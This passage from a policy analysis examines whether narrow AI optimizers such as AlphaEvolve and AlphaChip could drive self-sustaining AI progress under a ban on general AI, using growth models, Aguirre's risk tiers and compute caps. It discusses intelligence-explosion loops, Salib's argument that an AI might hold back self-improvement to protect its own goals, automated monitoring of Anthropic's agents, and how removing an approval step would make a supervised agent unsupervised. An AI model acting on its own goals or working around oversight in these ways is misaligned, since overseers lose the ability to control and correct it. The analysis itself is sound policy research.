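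They found most of the rest by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage at about 10²² FLOP, the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023. Another 3.7-fold gain came from better dividing compute between adding weights and adding data.

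Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold in this way, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale made up 88% of that gain if every doubling counts equally. But their largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. They also found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap with Transformers.

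If the result is roughly right, programs such as ASI-Arch could miss the most valuable inventions, because they score designs by training small models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that an LSTM can be more efficient than a Transformer at small scale, so a search with a small enough test might have rejected the Transformer. Better algorithms would also help large developers much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Gundlach and colleagues, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a similar period. A secret project with few chips could not count on gains that appear only in large runs.

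Training efficiency can appear to improve quickly even when developers discover nothing new. If they trained the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against an earlier Transformer. This is because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

### The 1% saving in proportion

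If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by 1% every 3.3 days. If they become 6 times as efficient, a 1% fall takes two days. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini was therefore equal to two to three days of ordinary algorithmic progress. It was equal to about two weeks of hardware progress, which raises FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.3 each year.

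Halving the cost of training would take 69 separate savings of 1%. A company could run many searches like AlphaEvolve's, but Amdahl's law limits how much they can save on the same code. Google Cloud was still citing the 23% and 1% figures in December 2025, and Google has not published a larger saving for Gemini since.

The comparison slightly understates the role of optimizers, because the yearly rates already include whatever tuning programs and other automated searches contributed, which nobody has measured.

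### What several optimizers could save together

Savings on different parts of the same training step add together, since each is a share of the original time. Savings on the FLOP needed and on the cost per FLOP multiply, because the cost formula multiplies those two terms. The following case combines gains from six kinds of optimizer under fairly generous assumptions, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

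| Optimizer | Assumption | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel writers | Kernels that take 80% of training time run 10% faster | 0.927 |
| Scheduling | Google's gain of 0.7% in capacity | 0.993 |
| Chip placement | Power falls by 8%, and electricity is 10% of the cost | 0.992 |
| Update rules | An automated search matches a gain like Muon's and saves 20% of the FLOP | 0.80 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Better settings save 10% of the FLOP | 0.90 |
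| Architecture search | A better design saves 10% of the FLOP | 0.90 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.59, a saving of 41%. But improvements to training often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, about a third less on a logarithmic scale than the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Reducing the gains in the last three rows by the same proportion raises the result to 0.68, a saving of 32%. That equals about four months of progress at a rate of 3-fold a year, or two and a half months at 6-fold.

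Most of the saving comes from the last three rows, which have the weakest support. No automated search has yet matched Muon's gain on a large language model, and the 10% figures for tuning and architecture are guesses. The first three rows alone give a saving of about 9%, and even that assumes that kernel writers can achieve the same gains in training that they have so far shown mainly in running models.

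A one-off saving of 9% to 32% would be worth a lot of money to a developer, but it wouldn't enable many new groups to train a general model. A group that can't afford a $100 million run probably can't afford a $68 million one either. The larger concern is that optimizers might help find new savings every year.

### Cheaper experiments and the remaining bottlenecks

Developers test new ideas by training models, so cheaper training also makes research cheaper. If costs fell by 32%, a laboratory could run 147 experiments for the price of 100. Engineers who spend less time on kernels can also do more research.

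Discoveries increase more slowly than the number of experiments, because researchers try the most promising ideas first. If discoveries rose with the square root of the number of experiments, for example, 47% more experiments would produce only 21% more discoveries. Those discoveries would make later experiments cheaper still, and the section "Whether the gains compound" examines this feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could hold research back even when others become plentiful:

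- **Ideas and human judgment.** AI may help with only some parts of research, for instance because it lacks good taste in choosing problems. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has also required more and more research effort.
- **Compute for experiments and for AI researchers.** Chips that run experiments are not available for training the final model or for running the AI systems that propose new ideas.
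- **Data.** A more efficient algorithm may not help much if a developer has run out of good text or examples of the work it wants a model to do.

The first of these is the most serious for narrow optimizers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes very good at particular kinds of optimization but not at finding other algorithmic improvements. Progress would then depend increasingly on the work that the optimizers can't do. This is Amdahl's law applied to research instead of computing time. If optimizers made a third of the research work instantaneous, the research would still take two-thirds as long as before.

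Experts disagree about how much a shortage of data would hold back an acceleration in AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. The results of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give this view some support, because most of the efficiency gains they measured came from using data, rather than weights, more efficiently. However, their method can't separate these gains from improvements in the data itself, which a developer can make only to data it already has.

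Large-scale tests are another bottleneck, because results from small models don't reliably predict which inventions will work in large ones. A developer may have to use a substantial share of its compute on these tests. Better kernels would reduce the chip time each test needs, but the developer would still need access to thousands of chips and would have to choose which few designs to test.

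## Whether the gains compound

Cheaper training lets a laboratory run more experiments, and those experiments can lead to further savings. How much this matters for a ban depends on whether each round of savings is larger or smaller than the last.

Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability would fall 3-fold every year without narrow optimizers, and that they cut it by a further 32%, as in the generous case in the previous section. In a year with that saving, the cost falls 4.4-fold. This table shows what could happen next.

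| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimizers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27-fold |
| One-off gain | 4.4 | 3 | 3 | 40-fold |
| Steady speedup, with a new 32% saving every year | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 86-fold |
| Self-sustaining loop, with the yearly fall itself growing 1.47-fold | 4.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 | About 270-fold |

After a one-off gain, progress returns to its old pace. With a steady speedup, progress stays faster but doesn't keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

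Many small savings can multiply into a large one without any loop. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's report on a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% each. AI agents had contributed only a little, so people found most of these savings.

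*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. A system has to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources, and each successor has to do the same. AlphaEvolve has the necessary link, because it sped up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its edits. But cutting Gemini's training time by 1% doesn't make it write better edits. Google could use the saved time to train a better model, but the improvement would be tiny. AlphaChip has an even weaker link, since a better TPU only lets it produce the same layouts sooner.

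### The growth model and r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems did all AI software research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips do more research, but the easiest discoveries would come first, so later ones would take more work.

The number r measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Economists often write this kind of model as

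dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is software efficiency, R is research effort and dA/dt is how fast A rises. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and r = λ/β.

While people do the research, R rises only if someone hires more of them or buys more chips for experiments. Once AI does all of it, R rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Setting R equal to A gives

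growth rate of A = A^(λ−β).

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 (meaning λ is larger than β), falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. The two runs below start with a doubling time of two months, with λ set to 1.

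| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.78 times | 2.38 times |
| AI researchers available | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 0.89 times | 1.19 times |
| First doubling | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Second | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Fifth | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Tenth | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| Total for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 13 months | 49 months |

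Discoveries get harder in both runs. When r is 1.2, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries, so progress speeds up. When r is 0.8, progress slows down, though a thousand-fold gain in four years would still be very fast.

The doubling times in the first run add up to only 18 months however many doublings there are, so something would have to stop it. Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles, the fixed number of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They think more efficient software could reduce both obstacles. That is plausible for small experiments, but less so for the large-scale tests that developers need before they trust a new method.

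Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates from 0.8 to 3.5 for various kinds of software, and a central estimate of 1.2 for AI, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues get almost exactly 1 because, by their figures, both efficiency and research effort at leading companies have been tripling each year. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

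The value also varies by problem. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that close to half the types barely improved in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year. The returns to an optimizer for one kind of problem may therefore be very different from the average for AI.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

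Improving software is only one way AI could help improve AI. Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. They estimate, as a percentage, the chance that each loop alone would produce accelerating progress once AI had fully automated the work.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
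|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model, and less for changes made after training | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to make enough chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

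They put the chance at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three, leaving out regulation and conflict. The percentages come from a companion piece, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which they call a rough research note, so the figures are best treated as informed guesses.

Narrow optimizers contribute most directly to the software loop, because most of them make training or experiments cheaper. But the loop also includes much that they don't do, such as deciding what a model should learn and inventing new kinds of training.

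Optimizers can do part of the work in the chip technology loop. Placement and circuit-design programs improve chips, but the loop also includes research on manufacturing processes and on the machines inside the factories. Even an excellent new design takes time to make up a large share of the world's AI chips. If the stock of those chips doubles every 12 months, as NVIDIA's sales suggest, factories need about a year to make as many new chips as already exist, on top of the lead times described in "Chip placement and automated chip design".

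The chip production loop would require robots to mine materials and to build and run factories. A narrow program might schedule a production line, but today's chip and code optimizers can do very little of this work.

Money also connects these loops, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening within AI companies. A developer that saves $32 million on a $100 million training run can spend the savings on more chips, so an optimizer can contribute to growth even if it never improves another optimizer.

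### The case that narrow systems are enough

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known argument for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task. AI research itself consists of such tasks, so services can automate more and more of the development of better services, without any single agent that rewrites itself or pursues goals of its own.

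The optimizers covered so far might compound each other's gains. An architecture search finds a more efficient model design, a kernel writer makes it run quickly, and a hyperparameter tuner finds good settings for it. Training becomes cheaper, so the architecture search can test more designs for the same money. A placement program helps design the next chip, which makes all of these searches cheaper again. Engineers or a simple script can pass the results from one program to the next, so no single program needs a model of the whole process.

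Cunningham and colleagues' model gives this idea some support. It separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. An acceleration could therefore begin in tasks that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while other abilities lagged.

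However, that acceleration might not produce a much better general model. If broad abilities depend on data that the optimizers can't supply, each gain in efficiency could improve those abilities less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that a narrow search could instead find an algorithm that learns from very few examples, leading to broad progress.

Drexler gives good reasons to think that self-improvement doesn't require a single general agent, but they don't show that a few programs for chips, kernels and training settings would be enough. His collection of services eventually covers almost any task, including creating new services, and his subtitle calls the collection a form of general intelligence.

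An AI system might also have reasons not to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that a more capable successor could have different goals and threaten the system that made it. Copying the original's programmed objective wouldn't solve this, because training can give a system goals that only resemble its objective. Salib expects a system advanced enough to do AI research to recognise this danger and hold off until it knows how to make a successor share its goals.

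Salib's argument requires a system with some understanding of its own goals. A program that lays out chips has no such understanding and no preference about what its chips are used to train. In a footnote, Salib says his argument doesn't apply to narrow, unaware systems that people use to improve AI, which he calls "a serious danger". Even if general systems did turn out to resist self-improvement, that resistance wouldn't slow narrow optimizers.

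### The case against

A narrow optimizer has a fixed goal. AlphaChip can find a better chip layout, but it can't discover that memory is now the bigger problem and switch to it. When it stops finding improvements, people have to find the next problem, decide how to score solutions and write an evaluator. EURISKO stalled for a related reason, since it needed Lenat to supply new ways of describing each field.

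The growth model shows how much this dependence on people matters. Suppose research effort combines people's work H with the optimizers' work, which grows with software efficiency A:

R = H^(1−s) × A^s.

Here s measures how strongly research effort responds to the optimizers' part. If H stays the same, progress is self-sustaining only if r × s is above 1. With r at 1.2, s would have to be above 0.83. If s is 0.25, r would have to be above 4, which is outside the range Davidson and colleagues cite. With r at 1.2 and s at 0.25, progress would slow down, with each doubling taking about 50% longer than the last, unless the developer hired more people or bought more chips.

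Diminishing returns also set in within each problem. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that several prominent researchers think agents are only picking the low-hanging fruit. If one robot can't reach the higher branches, a second one like it can't either. Similarly, a developer can run thousands of copies of a kernel optimizer, but they will all search for faster versions of the same kernels.

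Progress might also accelerate at first and then fade because of Amdahl's law, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If an optimizer halves the cost of one half of training every year, the total cost falls to 75% of the original in the first year, 62.5% in the second and 56% in the third, but never below 50%. Davidson and colleagues think a similar pattern is plausible for AI software as a whole, with rapid progress that slows after roughly a thousand-fold gain.

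Some algorithms also need more computing before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising algorithmic efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until T increases. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. Developers may also have found mainly large-scale methods because they expected to have more compute every year, in which case they might find different ones if it stopped growing.

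Finally, much of the work is choosing what to try. According to The Decoder, people in METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain. A narrow optimizer can test ideas with less effort, but people or a broader system must supply any idea outside its search.

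These objections are strong against a self-sustaining loop of narrow optimizers but weaker against a steady speedup, because engineers can keep finding savings for years by choosing new problems and writing new evaluators.

### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points have to roughly triple research effort, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

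Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the older model had not made them any more productive, each point raised their productivity by 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high, so the true effect is probably smaller still.

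The paper concludes that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold a year but list higher estimates, which change the result if research effort still triples each year:

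| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

AI progress would already be self-sustaining if the highest estimate and the engineers' own figures were both right, but that is hard to believe. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If AI has less than doubled research productivity over those 16 points, the gain is at most about 4% per point, which is below all three thresholds. The finding is Anthropic's own assessment, but the company has little reason to understate what its product can do.

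Other evidence suggests a stronger effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the code each engineer merges per day grew about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding within the company grew 100-fold in six months. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, but better research decisions would weaken the objection that AI can't choose what to work on.

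Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't imply endless acceleration, because such a system could still run into diminishing returns.

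Almost all of this evidence concerns general models that write code and help with many research tasks. Nobody has published an estimate of r or s for narrow optimizers alone. Narrow optimizers do less of the work than general models, so they are very unlikely to have a self-sustaining loop if general models don't yet have one. They could still strengthen a loop that general models drive, because cheaper training and experiments would help improve those models.

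## Whether today's best optimizers count as narrow

The optimizers with the best results on Google's and Meta's own code use general language models, so a ban on general AI might already cover them, depending on how a regulator decides whether a system is narrow. If it does, only programs such as AlphaChip and Bayesian tuners would fall outside the ban.

### Six systems under Aguirre's definitions

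Aguirre counts a system as strong in autonomy if it does long tasks with little oversight, in generality if it handles many tasks nobody trained it for, and in intelligence if it matches experts at what it does best. This table applies his definitions to six systems, with ByteDance's CUDA Agent as the kernel-specialized language model and Anthropic's Claude as the general coding agent. The last column gives the resulting risk tier, from RT-0 (no duties) to RT-3 (approval needed before training).

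| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Unclear: it tries thousands of layouts alone, but an engineer decides whether to use one | Weak: it only places chip components | Strong on Google's evidence, doubtful on public designs | RT-0 to RT-2 |
| Bayesian tuner | Unclear: it runs trials unattended, within ranges people set | Weak: it only picks values for settings | Probably strong: few people could weigh up dozens of earlier trials as well | RT-1 or RT-2 |
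| AlphaTensor | Unclear: it plays its game alone, but produces only a formula | Weak: it only looks for ways to multiply matrices | Strong: it beat a mathematical record | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| CUDA Agent | Strong: it writes, tests and revises a kernel for up to 150 turns | Disputable: ByteDance trained it for one job, but started from a general model | Probably strong: it beat a good compiler on 97% of tasks | RT-2 or RT-3 |
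| AlphaEvolve | Unclear: it writes and runs code for days, but in a fixed loop | Disputable: it takes any problem with an automatic score | Strong: it beat a rule by Google's experts | RT-1 to RT-3 |
| Claude | Strong: it can do most of a task from one instruction | Strong: it writes, reasons and programs | Strong: Aguirre already counts o3, an older model | RT-3 |

The autonomy column is the least certain. If any long unattended search counts as a "many-step task", all six systems are strong in autonomy, but a stricter reading would require the system to choose its own steps. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) draws a similar line between systems that use an LLM as an optimizer, such as AlphaEvolve, and coding agents, which make their own plans, use tools and call other agents. AlphaEvolve could therefore fall into any of three tiers, and its developer might need approval before training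 it or might not have to tell anyone.

Aguirre's examples make the generality column harder to apply. He describes narrow AI as trained for a particular task or small set of tasks and needing retraining for new ones. That description fits MuZero, which DeepMind trained separately for each game, yet he lists MuZero as general and AlphaFold as narrow. Most likely, he judges MuZero by its training method, which works on many games, and AlphaFold by the finished network.

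If regulators judged every system by its method, AlphaTensor would count as general too, because it learned in much the same way as DeepMind's programs for Go and chess. So would a Bayesian tuner, which can adjust a neural network, a chemical process or anything else that people can describe with a few numbers and a score. If regulators judged the finished network instead, both would still count as narrow, but so would MuZero.

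AlphaEvolve counts as general either way, because its method works on many kinds of problem and nobody retrains its LLM between them. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve relies on what its LLMs can already do, without training on the target problem.

### The dispute over AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues at Google call AlphaEvolve "general-purpose", while Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls it a "specialized" coding agent. The two descriptions don't really conflict, because the paper emphasises how many fields the system works in and the product page covers what customers can use it for. But a company seeking the safe harbor for narrow systems would quote the product page.

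Each run of AlphaEvolve is narrow if judged by its task. When Google used it to choose tile sizes for a Gemini kernel, the run could only produce another rule for choosing tile sizes. This fits Aguirre's point that narrow AI has a predictable scope even when nobody can predict its results.

Almost any system counts as narrow under this test if a regulator looks at one task at a time. A general coding agent has a narrow task when someone asks it to fix one bug. But a regulator has to classify the product before customers decide what to do with it, and AlphaEvolve has also scheduled data-centre jobs, edited circuits and searched for mathematical objects.

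AlphaEvolve is general if judged by its parts, because it contains Gemini. Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that it is misleading to call language models narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that developers train them only to predict words. But a test based on parts would also count an app as general if it used an LLM only to sort emails. A regulator could avoid this by approving or banning the LLM itself and ignoring the software around it.

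A regulator has to test the whole system as well as the LLM inside it because, as Aguirre says, software around a model can dramatically increase its abilities. In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong in generality but weak in autonomy and intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. Suppose an engineer connects such a model to an evaluator and a loop like AlphaEvolve's. The loop runs thousands of attempts without supervision, and the evaluator discards the bad ones, so the best result can be far better than the model's usual answer. The combined system might be strong in all three properties even though its LLM is strong in only one and the loop is a short, ordinary program.

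AlphaEvolve is general-purpose if judged by the problems it accepts, because it takes any problem whose solutions a computer can score. Google DeepMind (2025) contrasts it with AlphaTensor, which specialized in matrix multiplication, and Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reports that the general-purpose system beat the specialized one. The range of problems a system accepts is the most sensible test for a law, because it reflects what people can do with the product.

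A Bayesian tuner also accepts any problem with a score, so that ability alone doesn't show that an optimizer is general. But people have to reduce a problem to a few numbers before a tuner can work on it, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite the program. Some of AlphaEvolve's generality comes from its users, who have to write the evaluator.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) says that AlphaEvolve can't analyse code across several files, and that a shortage of good ideas can hold back this kind of search. The paper introduces DeepEvolve, which adds a research step, cross-file editing and a separate debugging agent. DeepEvolve improved on evolution alone. Developers therefore have a practical reason to make their optimizers more general, and each such change weakens the case for calling them narrow.

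AlphaEvolve, as Google sells it, is not narrow by this standard. A version that could adjust only one kernel and had a locked evaluator would more plausibly qualify for the safe harbor for narrow systems. But its maker would have to stop users from replacing the evaluator, and anyone who downloads an open system such as OpenEvolve can replace it in minutes. The premise that a narrow program can beat experts without supervision therefore has to rest on systems like AlphaTensor, whose effect on AI costs has been much smaller.

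### What the LLM and the loop each contribute

Taking away general models would shut AlphaEvolve down if nearly all of its performance came from its LLM, Gemini. If most of the performance came from the evolutionary loop, a developer could replace Gemini with a small permitted model and lose little performance. Researchers test this with ablations, which remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets.

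In ablation tests, Novikov and colleagues found that evolution, background information and a strong LLM all help AlphaEvolve, and that it does worse when it can change only part of a program instead of the whole file. Assumpção and colleagues compared the full CodeEvolve with versions that had simpler evolution or none, and concluded that the combination of components mattered more than any single one.

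These experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from the LLM and how much from the loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full system raises a score by 10 points, the LLM without the loop raises it by 4, and the loop with a weak LLM raises it by 5. Removing the loop then lowers the gain by 6 points and weakening the LLM lowers it by 5, which adds up to more than the whole gain because some of it depends on both. The ablations do show that a developer who had to give up Gemini would lose some of the gain. CodeEvolve's results with a model of 30 billion weights suggest that the developer would keep much of it.

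### General agents that already do this work

A sceptic could call narrow optimizers a side issue, because general agents now do the same work. The best evidence comes from a test that Anthropic gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which is close to what AlphaEvolve does.

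In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as an estimate for real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code that trains the largest models probably leaves far less, as AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini suggests. The comparison between models is more useful because both started from the same code. The newer model's speedup was about 17 times as large as the older one's. However, Anthropic chose the test and ran it on its own products.

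In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least AL3, where the AI does large pieces under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The 26% describes how people and AI share the work, so it doesn't mean that research went 26% faster.

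Some newer figures come from October. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says Anthropic's engineers were committing code about five times as often as six months earlier, though the company's report notes that more code isn't necessarily better code. According to the website Globaia, METR spent August to October investigating inside Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews, and found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. This is a secondhand summary, but METR is independent of Anthropic, and well-specified tasks are what optimizers do.

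Outsiders still have little evidence about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that this evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. The lack of full automation isn't very reassuring, though, because AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this.

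The sceptic is mostly right about the present. Specialized training can still win on a particular job, as CUDA Agent did against Claude Opus 4.5 on kernels, but general agents do far more of the work in AI laboratories than narrow programs. A ban would change that, because Claude would need RT-3 approval. No developer could currently get this approval, so Anthropic would have to withdraw Claude or limit it severely. Anyone who then wanted to build a prohibited system would depend on the remaining tools and any code that agents had written before the ban.

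### If a ban left no LLMs

Developers would still have placement software, autotuning compilers, Bayesian tuners and programs like AlphaTensor. These all work, but their measured gains are modest. Better placement, for example, cut power use by at most about 8%. People would also have to choose every problem for these tools to solve.

AI progress might still be quick. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that training algorithms became about 2.7 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, and for most of that time LLMs were too weak to help with research. People made those gains with some help from narrow tools and with ever more computing for experiments. Without LLMs, algorithmic progress might return to roughly that rate, or a lower one if the law also limited computing. Such a ban would still permit narrow optimizers, but human researchers would do more to keep costs falling.

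### If only small, specialized models remained

Small kernel-writing models already exist. *KernelBrain* (2026) cites two, KernelLLM and ByteDance's cudaLLM-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Specialized models have had mixed results. CUDA Agent did very well on KernelBench, but the one specially trained system in the FastKernels tests did worse than the general coding agents.

Small models can also drive an evolutionary search, as in FunSearch and CodeEvolve. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that keeps training its LLM during the search, and Assumpção and colleagues list the system as running on a model with 8 billion weights.

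A weaker model can make up for worse ideas with more attempts, but only when each test takes little computing. FunSearch needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. If each test took an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour, 5,000 attempts would cost $10,000 and a million would cost $2 million. Small models are therefore a good substitute for larger ones in optimizing kernels, which a computer can time in seconds, but a poor one in searching for new architectures or update rules, which need a training run for each test.

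A small model isn't necessarily a specialized one, either. The open model behind CodeEvolve can write many kinds of programs, and CUDA Agent started as a general model. Its extra training helped a great deal, but what it had already learned may have helped too, so its results don't show what a model trained only on kernels could do. Developers would have to learn that if the law also banned the general models they start from.

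### If today's general models stayed as supervised tools

A milder law would forbid new general models but let companies keep using current ones under human supervision. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never gets more capable than it is now. It argues that if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people could choose them while Claude did the rest, and each researcher would get far more done.

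In one Anthropic experiment, people chose a problem in AI safety, training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor, and decided how to score the results. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, but their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents were general systems and designed every experiment themselves, but people used them much as an engineer uses AlphaEvolve.

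Supervising AI agents takes time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but that agents spent about 80% of their sessions waiting for a person. If those hours include waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for each hour a person worked. Setting up and supervising agents grew from 10% to 22% of people's sessions with them between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

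A law that required a person to approve each important step would keep those delays, but one that accepted automatic supervision might change very little. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents work at Anthropic at any time, and that monitoring software checks every action before it happens. The software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

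Aguirre's definition of autonomy makes this kind of exemption awkward. A system counts as autonomous if people could easily make it work without oversight, and a developer can do that to a supervised agent by removing the approval step. Regulators who applied the definition strictly would have to ban the supervised version too. If they exempted it, developers would keep the strongest existing optimizers.

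Freezing the models wouldn't stop people from getting more out of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled an agent's scores without changing its LLM. AlphaEvolve found its faster Gemini kernel with the older Gemini 2.0 models. Engineers could keep writing new evaluators for a frozen model for years, and some of the resulting savings would make a prohibited training run cheaper.

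## Compute caps as a limit on what optimizers can deliver

A regulator can count the FLOP that go into a model even without being able to decide whether AlphaEvolve is narrow. Aguirre therefore backs up his tiers with limits on computation that apply to every AI system, whatever its autonomy, generality or intelligence. These limits work much better against optimizers of chips and kernels, which only help a developer reach the limit sooner and more cheaply, than against optimizers of training algorithms, which let the developer build a more capable model without exceeding it.

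### The two limits

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and operation at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He admits that computation is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but inspectors can measure it. To help enforce the caps, chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" (by default the company that sold them) to keep computing.

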